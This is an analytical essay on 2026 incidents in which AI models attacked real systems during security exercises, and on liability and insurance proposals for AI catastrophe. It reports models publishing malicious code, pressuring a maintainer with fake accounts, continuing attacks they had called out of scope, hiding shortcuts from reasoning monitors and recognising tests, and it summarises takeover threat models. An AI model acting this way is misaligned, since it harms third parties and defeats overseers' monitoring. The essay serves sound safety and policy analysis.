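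Google has published a case in which training made a model less open about its faults. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other models to check this reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of all its shortcuts that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

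A manager who saw only the 61% fall would have thought the training had succeeded. Dragan and Popa use the case to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Doing so could easily make the reasoning look better, but Google would lose some of its ability to find out what the models are doing. Google is therefore giving up an apparent improvement that might have impressed customers or a court, which is some evidence that a developer can care about more than visible faults.

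A model's reasoning may become less informative even if developers do not train on it directly. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small-scale experiments in which researchers penalised models for mentioning in their final answers that they had cheated. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, although the researchers had not penalised the reasoning. These are early results from artificial tasks, but developers routinely train on final answers, so the effect would be hard to avoid if it also occurs in commercial models.

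Developers also make mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such accident. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published the criticism, adds that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its case for the model's safety, and that OpenAI appears to have avoided the problem. An incentive to be careful could help prevent these accidents, because keeping the reasoning out of the training signal takes good engineering practice.

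### Models that attacked real systems

The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far of a serious fault that developers' tests had missed. Anthropic eventually found four such incidents in its own tests, involving four models. Each model was told to break into a fictional target as a security exercise. It was also told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package and gained access to a real security company's database. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real targets in other incidents.

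A separate incident occurred in July, during a UK AISI test with internet access deliberately switched on and some safety filters switched off. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

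At first Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated, so they seemed to have made an honest mistake. In September Anthropic withdrew that account and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote.

Its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of these results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs after only 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed key moments with stronger evidence that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged this more often but was no less likely to go ahead. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet, and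 even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

Reminders of the rules wore off quickly. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 immediately before its next action which systems were off limits, it stopped 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time after three more turns.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between what the model said and what it did. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary when Mythos 5 was about to attack the maintainer, then let it continue in a simulation. The edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It nevertheless continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling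 it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. But three are enough to show that a model can answer correctly about a situation and then act against that answer, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suspected. A developer that relied on the answers would have been misled.

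Mythos 5's reasoning could also mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the worst incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 had tried to evade oversight, so a model can apparently hide a fault from a monitor without intending to.

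Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid reason the researchers found, in any of the models, supported that conclusion. But the researchers had no access to Anthropic's training process. When Anthropic examined it, milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and in Mythos 5 they fell from 3.4% of training episodes to 2.0%. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

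### Why incentives might fix only visible failures

Researchers worried about hidden faults long before these incidents. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that society will use AI to pursue whatever it can measure, such as profits or reported crime, because such measures are easier to train on than what people actually want. He expected that people would notice and correct measures that go wrong for a while, but that fewer would understand AI systems and the economy around them well enough to do this as both became more complicated.

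Christiano also described a more abrupt failure. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would behave well while people could still correct it, because good behaviour would earn it more responsibility. Attempts to remove these systems work only while the people or programs checking them understand more than the systems do. After that, the systems that remain are the ones that are good at avoiding detection. The failure might become visible only in a crisis, when many systems go wrong together and it is too late to recover.

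Ajeya Cotra developed the argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagined a company that trains a very capable model, Alex, by having people rate its work on many kinds of task. The company fixes the safety problems it can see but is otherwise racing to build more powerful AI. The raters make mistakes, so on some tasks Alex gets a higher rating by telling them what they want to hear than by being honest. Training therefore favours a model that works out what will earn a high rating and does that, a strategy Cotra called "playing the training game".

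If the company catches Alex in a lie and penalises it, Alex may learn to be honest or may learn to lie only when it won't be caught. Both lessons fit the company's data, but the second earns more reward wherever the raters can be fooled, just as the hidden cheater outscored the honest coder. If Alex learned the second lesson, it would behave well while people controlled its rewards, but would have less reason to once it was powerful enough to take that control away.

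On this view, stronger incentives don't solve the problem. A larger fine makes the company more eager to remove the lies it can find, but its methods for removing them teach the model concealment. Cotra did not think this outcome was inevitable. Her title refers to a company that takes no specific countermeasures, and she expected that some could help. But a company would have to pay for countermeasures against a fault that its own tests had not detected.

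The argument depends on several disputed assumptions. The model has to understand its situation well enough to predict when raters can be fooled. Dishonesty has to earn more reward than honesty often enough in training to outweigh the many cases in which honesty earns just as much. And training has to produce a general strategy of maximising reward rather than a simpler habit of being honest, even though both might fit almost all the data.

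### The optimists' reply

Optimists expect the visible failures to give enough warning. Weaker models would probably deceive their developers clumsily and get caught before any model was prepared to do it on a large scale. Developers would then look for the cause, since a fault they only patch tends to return in another form and cost them more. A model trained to behave well in many situations might also behave well in new ones, so its developer wouldn't need to anticipate every failure. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made part of this case in a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts. He expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to correct safety problems rather than work around them.

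Small failures came before the 2026 incidents. In July, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability (*Updates on AISI's work*). Anthropic had itself published milder examples of the same faults. One model had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and another had searched for users' login details without permission.

These warnings didn't prevent the incidents. Anthropic knew that the tendencies existed, but its checks before release didn't show that the problem was so severe. NASA's engineers misjudged the damaged O-rings in much the same way before the Challenger disaster.

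The incidents were attacks on real systems but did relatively little harm, so they serve as warnings. The small amount of harm also limits the legal pressure they put on developers. Courts award damages for harm, so a developer may owe little or nothing for a near miss unless the law makes developers pay for near misses too, as some reformers propose.

Anthropic did look for causes. It scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar incidents, removed or repaired many of the training tasks in which models had behaved badly, and added tests based on what had gone wrong. In one experiment that supports this approach, its researchers recreated part of an attack that OpenAI's agents had made on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight commercial Claude models they tried carried out the attack, but a version they had deliberately trained to cheat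 on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. If learning to cheat makes a model more willing to attack, removing opportunities to cheat from training addresses one cause of such attacks.

But commercial considerations had helped create the problem. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had some early training tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits. Some were impossible, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic expected its users to prefer the version without them too, so it released that one.

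Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers returned to a point midway through Mythos 5's training and continued with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 (least biased reasoning) to 10 (most biased), the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The company has said it won't accept the same compromise in more powerful models.

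This decision follows the pattern in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Employees could notice the difference in usability within hours of using the two versions, while the difference in safety was too small for the tests to measure reliably. Anthropic had an incentive to avoid known dangers and didn't ignore one, but it gave up some safety because the benefit of keeping it was hard to see.

The results are mixed on whether good dispositions generalise. Biased reasoning became less common in Anthropic's newest models before the company began tracking it closely. Anthropic describes this as better behaviour spreading from unrelated changes in training. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most of the safety-related properties they studied in Gemini came from its initial training on text combined with training on example responses, not from later training by reward. If so, good behaviour may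 not depend on rewarding the right answer in each situation. The researchers warn that the result may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

Mythos 5 is the main counterexample. It could usually identify an attack as wrong when asked, but it still attacked in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues think its safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult work. The cheating model studied by MacDiarmid and colleagues had the same weakness after ordinary safety training.

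None of this comes close to confirming Christiano and Cotra's worst fears. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models worked alone on their assigned tasks, and the company found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the task. Google's model became less open after the penalty, but that doesn't show that it planned to deceive anyone. Both cases are evidence that correcting the behavior a developer can see may leave the underlying tendency in place, which is the simpler claim that Christiano and Cotra's arguments rest on.

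### Whether newer models improved

If developers are fixing the causes of misbehavior, newer models should behave better than older ones. Two sets of simulated tests allow that comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted how often its own models took any severely harmful action in an exercise with no permitted solution.

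| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI's test) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic's test) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not included |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not included |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not included |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not included |

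The Claude models that came after Mythos 5 did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests, but they did not clearly improve on older models in Anthropic's test, where Opus 4.6 had scored 21%. OpenAI's models got worse from one version to the next, but GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

The two tests also produced very different results for Opus 5, which looks almost safe in UK AISI's test but still worrying in Anthropic's. Anthropic counted more kinds of harmful action, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke them. A regulator or insurer that set a limit of 5% would pass Opus 5 on UK AISI's test and fail it on Anthropic's.

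Opus 5.5 never attempted an attack in 300 runs, but its true rate in exercises like these could still be about 1%, or 3% if only the 100 different scenarios count as independent. GPT-5.5 also never attempted one, but the main reason it gave was some practical obstacle, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's result may therefore reflect limits on its ability more than its disposition, and a more capable model with the same disposition could be dangerous.

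Test recognition also makes Anthropic's improvement uncertain. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better dispositions or are better at noticing tests. Either would explain the fall from 60% to nearly zero.

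Anthropic has some evidence for a real improvement. In its own test, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and they were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude this. The experiment with extra training tasks also shows that a specific change in training can reduce biased reasoning. But both results come from simulations, so the models might still act differently in real work.

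Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could in principle settle the matter. Anthropic used one tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences and another that measures how closely that activity resembles what usually comes before a particular word. The results weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. They also suggested that another model was rationalising its decision to continue. But the first tool can produce false explanations, and the second produces only scores for single words. Anthropic's researchers trusted models' written reasoning and answers to questions more, even though Mythos 5 had contradicted itself when they pressed it about the harm it might be doing.

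## Proposals to make companies pay for catastrophes in advance

A court can make a developer pay only after harm has happened, and only as much as the developer has. After a large catastrophe, most of the losses would go uncompensated, and after an extreme one there might be no courts left to hear the case. Some scholars therefore want to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens, while they can still pay. Whoever sets the charge has to estimate how dangerous a model is, and developers' own tests often fail to reveal this.

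### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked out the most detailed plan. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that developers of advanced AI should be strictly liable for the harm it causes and required to insure against it. He also wants juries to award punitive damages when a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe.

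In his main example, an AI system has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces some and hides this from the staff. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The system was plainly misaligned, and the developer was lucky that the misalignment was revealed by a relatively small harm. If a jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the developer also pays the expected loss of $2 billion, or $20 million to each participant. A large developer could pay that amount, though none could pay the full $1 trillion.

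Weil wants strict liability because he expects courts applying negligence to ask only whether a developer followed established safety practices. No practices yet make a very capable model reliably safe, so a developer could follow all the established ones and still release a dangerous model. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares such a developer to someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger, both of which already carry strict liability.

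The insurance requirement is meant for developers who underrate the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies that release the most are the ones that judge their models safest, even if that judgment is irrational. The threat of damages does little to deter such a company because it doesn't expect to pay them. Under Weil's plan, it would also have to persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up the money, before it could release the model.

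### The formula

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- **S** is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- **N** is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the model.
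- **C_P** is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and **C_T** is the total expected compensation for everyone the system harms.
- **E_P** measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, E_P is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- **E_A** is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

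Suppose the system in the drug trial also makes arithmetic mistakes that give another 100 patients wrong doses, costing each of them $100,000. Total compensation is now $20 million. Deception gets an E_P of 0.9 because precautions against it would also do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, while the arithmetic mistakes get 0.1 because precautions against them would do little, so the average is 0.5. Each deceived participant then receives $2 billion × (0.1/20) × (0.9/0.5), or $18 million, and each patient with a wrong dose receives $2 million, which keeps the total at $2 billion.

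If the developer fixes only the arithmetic, it saves $10 million in compensation but still owes $2 billion in punitive damages, all of which now goes to the deceived participants. If it halves the risk of catastrophe, it saves $1 billion even if the same number of people get hurt. Ordinary damages give a developer no such reason to train away a tendency that has not yet done harm. But the developer gains from that retraining only if the court can tell that the risk has fallen.

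### Removing the warning signs

A developer facing these damages could try to eliminate near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said this possibility worries him. His formula is supposed to prevent it, because N stays the same unless the catastrophic risk falls, and the weight on E_P directs most of the damages to injuries that share a cause with the catastrophe. He admits one exception, that a developer pays no punitive damages if it eliminates every injury for which someone could sue.

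Much depends on the court, as the earlier example of the developer with $2 billion shows. The developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss and could not pay $8 billion of it, so the expected unpaid loss is $80 million a year. Suppose near misses do little harm themselves and are ten times as common as catastrophes, so that the developer has a 10% chance of one each year. If a court awards $800 million for each near miss, the developer pays an average of $80 million a year, which equals the expected unpaid loss.

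The developer can spend $30 million a year on extra training. The table shows how much this training reduces its expected damages of all kinds.

| Effect of the training | Saving if the court estimates the risk correctly | Saving if the court always awards $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Halves both near misses and catastrophes | $50 million | $50 million |
| Halves catastrophes only | $50 million | $10 million |
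| Halves near misses only | Nothing | $40 million |

The proposal works as Weil intends if the court is accurate. The developer then pays for training that makes a catastrophe less likely, which it would not have done under ordinary damages, and doesn't pay for training that only removes near misses. If the court can't tell these two kinds of training apart, the developer gains more from hiding a dangerous tendency than from removing one that never shows.

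To decide correctly, a court would have to know whether training had changed a model's disposition or taught the model to hide it. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine which had happened in the newer Claude models, even after running thousands of simulations. The weight on E_P doesn't avoid the problem, because it is an estimate of how much training against one fault reduces another.

### What a jury would have to estimate

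Weil suggests estimating N from tests of the model. For each route to a catastrophe, testers would estimate the chance that the model could take it and, if so, the chance that it would. If those chances are 10% and 1%, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, that route adds $1 billion to N. Weil treats the total as a lower limit, because testers won't think of every route. The second chance, which depends on the model's disposition, is harder to measure than the first, which depends on its abilities. A model that recognises tests could make the second chance look much smaller than it is.

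Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk's size, and that a jury is better placed to make that estimate than a regulator writing rules in advance. By the time of a trial, a specific system has failed in a specific way, and experts for both sides can explain what the failure reveals. He also thinks large jury errors won't undermine the incentive as long as they aren't mostly in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

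The comparison with regulators is fair, but large errors do more damage than Weil acknowledges. Suppose a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $4 billion, when the right figure is $2 billion. A developer with $3 billion would pay only $1.5 billion on average, because it would go bankrupt after paying $3 billion of the larger award. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that developers would learn very little from such awards about what to change, and that a company might do better to spend its money on lawyers than on safety.

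American law is a further obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to let those damages greatly exceed the compensation. In Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. He said on AXRP that he doesn't expect courts to make such a large change by themselves. State legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and he thinks a statute that gave developers clear warning might also satisfy the US Supreme Court.

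### Catastrophes without near misses

In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that his scheme wouldn't work for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. He calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover losses up to 1,000 times the most a company can insure. If there are only ten, the damages can't deal with the most extreme risks.

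He told AXRP that insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion. The table applies that limit to a model with a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. It shows how much a court would have to award after a near miss for the developer's expected payments to equal the full $2 billion in expected harm.

| Chance of a near miss that leads to damages | Near misses per catastrophe | Damages needed | Could the developer insure? |
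|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 500 | $2 billion | Yes |
| 20% | 100 | $10 billion | Barely |
| 2% | 10 | $100 billion | No |
| 0.2% | 1 | $1 trillion | No |

The $2 billion award in the drug trial is therefore large enough only if an incident of that kind was almost certain to happen. The models that Christiano and Cotra feared most, which behave well until nobody can stop them, would be in the bottom rows of the table.

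Weil replies that near misses don't have to happen to influence a developer, because a developer that expects them will already be taking care. Weil also argues that some dangerous systems will be too short-sighted to hide, or will try to escape human control and fail. Even if one model gives no warning, a slightly different version might, so its developer would still have to worry.

The attacks on real systems in 2026 partly support Weil, because capable models misbehaved openly before they had done anything catastrophic. But those incidents caused little or no harm, and his scheme works only if there is an injured person who can sue. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for drugs.

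### Whether developers already fear disaster

Some doubt that these proposals would change much. A model that caused $1 billion of damage would already be a disaster for Microsoft or Meta, so their managers have strong reasons to prevent it even without new laws.

Weil answers that a company stands to lose far less than the world does. Suppose a release has a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. A company worth $1 trillion that counts only its own money has an expected gain of $50 billion and an expected loss of $1 million. US agencies value a life at about $10 million in their cost-benefit analyses, so the death of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of $80 billion. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to go ahead with the release, even though it is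 a bad bet for everyone else.

The sceptics have a stronger case for smaller disasters. Boeing already had billions of dollars at stake in the 737 MAX, and a larger penalty might not have helped, because its managers misjudged the danger. Compulsory insurance would help more than extra damages with such mistakes, if the insurer saw the danger the managers missed.

### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler scheme in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. Hanson isn't very worried about this happening soon, and he wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. Like Weil, he would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance. His formula for the total damages is

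D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims and lawmakers choose M and F in advance. N means something different here than in Weil's formula. It counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
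- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole from someone other than its owner

Hanson didn't suggest values for M and F. If M is $10 million and F is 3, a developer whose system does $10 million of harm would owe $180 million if two of the conditions apply and about $4.9 billion if five do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, said he could see the rule helping if every country enforced it.

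A jury would find it easier to count conditions than to estimate the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. It could establish theft from records of what the system did, though a change in its values would be much harder to prove. Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary, since all eight conditions count equally and several are matters of degree. Developers would also know from a fixed list which traits will be expensive, so they would have good reason to train against theft and deception but none to look for dangers that aren't listed.

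### The case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, thinks strict liability is the wrong rule for the largest risks. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical developer that has $5 billion, could cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns show the cost of each choice.

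| Programme | Price | Chance of the harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme, the developer complies, because it can spend $50 million and owe nothing. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage the comprehensive programme too, but his numbers don't support that for a company this size. If courts required the comprehensive programme, complying would cost $200 million, so the developer would keep the basic one, at an expected cost of $60 million. Complying would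 be cheaper only if the developer had more than $30 billion in assets. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here but falls far short of what society needs.

Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law can't cover the decision to release a model. Courts have held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks they could rule the same way on a developer that releases an AI model it couldn't make safe. He also worries that strict liability doesn't account for benefits to other people. A developer that had to pay for every misuse of its model's code would make the model refuse requests that are nearly always harmless.

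A victim suing for negligence would normally have to show what the developer did wrong in training or testing, which may take expertise that few people outside the industry have. Ramakrishnan would let the case go to a jury without that evidence if the model did something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or if the model plainly fell short of the safety people expect. The court would then have to judge only the model's behaviour, which is much easier to observe than its training. The developer could still defend itself by showing it had taken reasonable care, so it would have more reason to run recognised tests and keep up with its rivals' precautions than to look for faults that nobody in the industry yet tests for.

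Liability might give a developer a reason not to look for dangers, because an investigation creates documents that a victim's lawyer can use against it. Ramakrishnan thinks any form of liability has this effect, and he finds it especially disturbing for AI because society depends on developers to discover the risks. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download. If criminals then use the model in an attack, victims will struggle to prove which model it was, so publishing can reduce the developer's legal risk even though it is the more dangerous kind of release. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harm and disclose it, or that don't hire independent evaluators.

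A company that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit may also take bigger risks, since it has little left to lose and only a large success can save it. For an AI developer, that could mean racing to release a more powerful model.

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability can't replace safety rules enforced in advance. In 2024, he, van der Merwe and Anderljung had similarly described lawsuits as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives and to support it afterwards. They pointed out that cases can take years or decades, and that most settle before a court decides anything other developers could learn from. Weil accepts that litigation may be too slow, so he wants legislatures to announce the liability rules before the first case. He doubts that regulators know enough to write good safety rules, because even developers don't know how to make very capable models safe.

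Weil and Ramakrishnan may disagree less than they appear to. Weil admits that his insurance requirement is partly a form of regulation, since a company must meet it before releasing a model. The strongest reason for Ramakrishnan's kind of regulation is that an inspector can ask to see a company's tests and training records before anyone is hurt.

### Insurers and nuclear power

Commercial nuclear power is the usual precedent for insuring a catastrophe. Electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits their liability and requires them to carry insurance. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry as a whole covers about the next $13 billion, and the government stands behind the rest.

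*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), by the AI policy researcher Cristian Trout, proposes making AI developers alone strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would have to carry insurance up to that limit. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so if the new limit is well above the developer's assets, mandatory insurance would make it pay for more of the risk than it does now. Trout doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

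Trout expects insurers to act as private inspectors, as they do in nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the industry's liability cover, sends engineers to its customers' plants and shares their recommendations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that the insurer can add a surcharge to a plant's premium based on these inspections, and that the surcharges correlate with the federal nuclear regulator's findings. The industry also has its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to Trout, when a utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's two top executives.

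The correlation suggests that insurers can tell a well-run nuclear plant from a badly run one. It doesn't show that insurance made the plants safer, since regulators were inspecting them too. An insurer's engineers can also examine a reactor's pumps and valves and know from physics what happens if they fail. Insurers could check that an AI developer runs certain tests, protects its model from theft and doesn't use the model's reasoning as a training signal. They couldn't check the model's dispositions in the same way, so they would mostly base premiums on the precautions that are easiest to inspect.

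Van der Merwe and colleagues report doubts about how well insurers monitor their customers, and note that insurers usually insist on a cap. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which events count as an "AI incident". Capacity is also a problem, because Trout's $200 billion is 20 times the largest policies Weil knows of. A reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong suggested requiring the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, which is closer to what the market might supply.

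Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI, in which the law limits an operator's liability and regulators protect the public. He argues that this works for reactors because engineers know how to make them safe. Nobody can yet write equivalent safety rules for AI, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Kierans and colleagues likewise point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm. But no developer or insurer could bear the largest losses, so Weil's plan still depends on punitive damages for near misses, and on enough near misses occurring.

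### The state as insurer

Trout proposes that the government charge developers in advance for losses that no private insurer would cover. Developers would pay a fee for every large training run, based on the expected cost of the disasters that the model might cause. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million. Developers would pay before anyone was hurt, so the fee would apply even to catastrophes that give no warning. Like the tax on expected harm that Shavell considered, the fee depends on knowing the probabilities.

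Trout would get the risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, most of them independent and some employed by the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would pay a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts say that the risk is above 1%, but on average they predicted that only 15% would say so, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. The idea is that people who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so an honest answer should earn the most on average if most other people are honest too. Because developers have an interest in low fees, the government could ignore the answers of a developer's employees when setting that developer's fee.

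The survey can reveal what experts believe, including things that developers know and regulators don't, but it can't make those beliefs correct. Before the 2026 incidents, for example, Anthropic's staff would probably have underestimated Mythos 5's risk even if they had answered honestly.

The fee may also do little to change how a developer trains a particular model. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators once paid for government cover because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to take other precautions. His own fee would depend on the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in efficiency. Unless the government also adjusts it for each developer's precautions, a careful company would pay the same as a careless one that trained a model of the same size. Both would have a reason to train smaller models and to support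 research that lowers the experts' estimates for everyone. Trout would use the fees to help pay for that research, adding the most public money to projects that many developers choose to fund.

Weil prefers damages to a tax because two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Governments can tax carbon dioxide by the tonne because each tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. Trout's scheme is based on something that is easy to observe but only loosely related to a model's disposition. Weil's would base damages on the risk itself, which a jury would have to measure.

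### The law in late 2026

No country has adopted Weil's punitive damages or Trout's fee. Private insurers have mostly been moving away from AI risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. However, in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for businesses that lose money when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Insurers can measure such failures by counting errors, but covering them does little to prepare anyone for a catastrophe.

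The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets people claim for injury or damaged property without proving that the developer was careless. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once they have shown that it is likely. The directive should give developers more reason to fix faults that hurt identifiable people, but it gives them no added reason to prevent losses beyond what they can pay. The EU abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in early 2025.

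American proposals take opposite approaches. A bill in Illinois would limit the liability of developers that publish safety reports. A court can easily check whether a company has published a report, but publishing one doesn't necessarily make the company's model safer. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned in 2024 that such limits reduce a company's incentive to do more than the law requires, and could stop safety practices from developing beyond an early stage.

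Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which he describes in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). It covers cases where a model does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, such as stealing identities to make money for its user. The original developer would be liable if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. The victim would not have to find a flaw in the training. The bill would therefore give developers a reason to train models not to break the law in pursuit of a goal, at least where victims can discover what happened.

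The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would apply a similar idea nationally. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see problems in a model's training that an outside insurer or court would miss. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.
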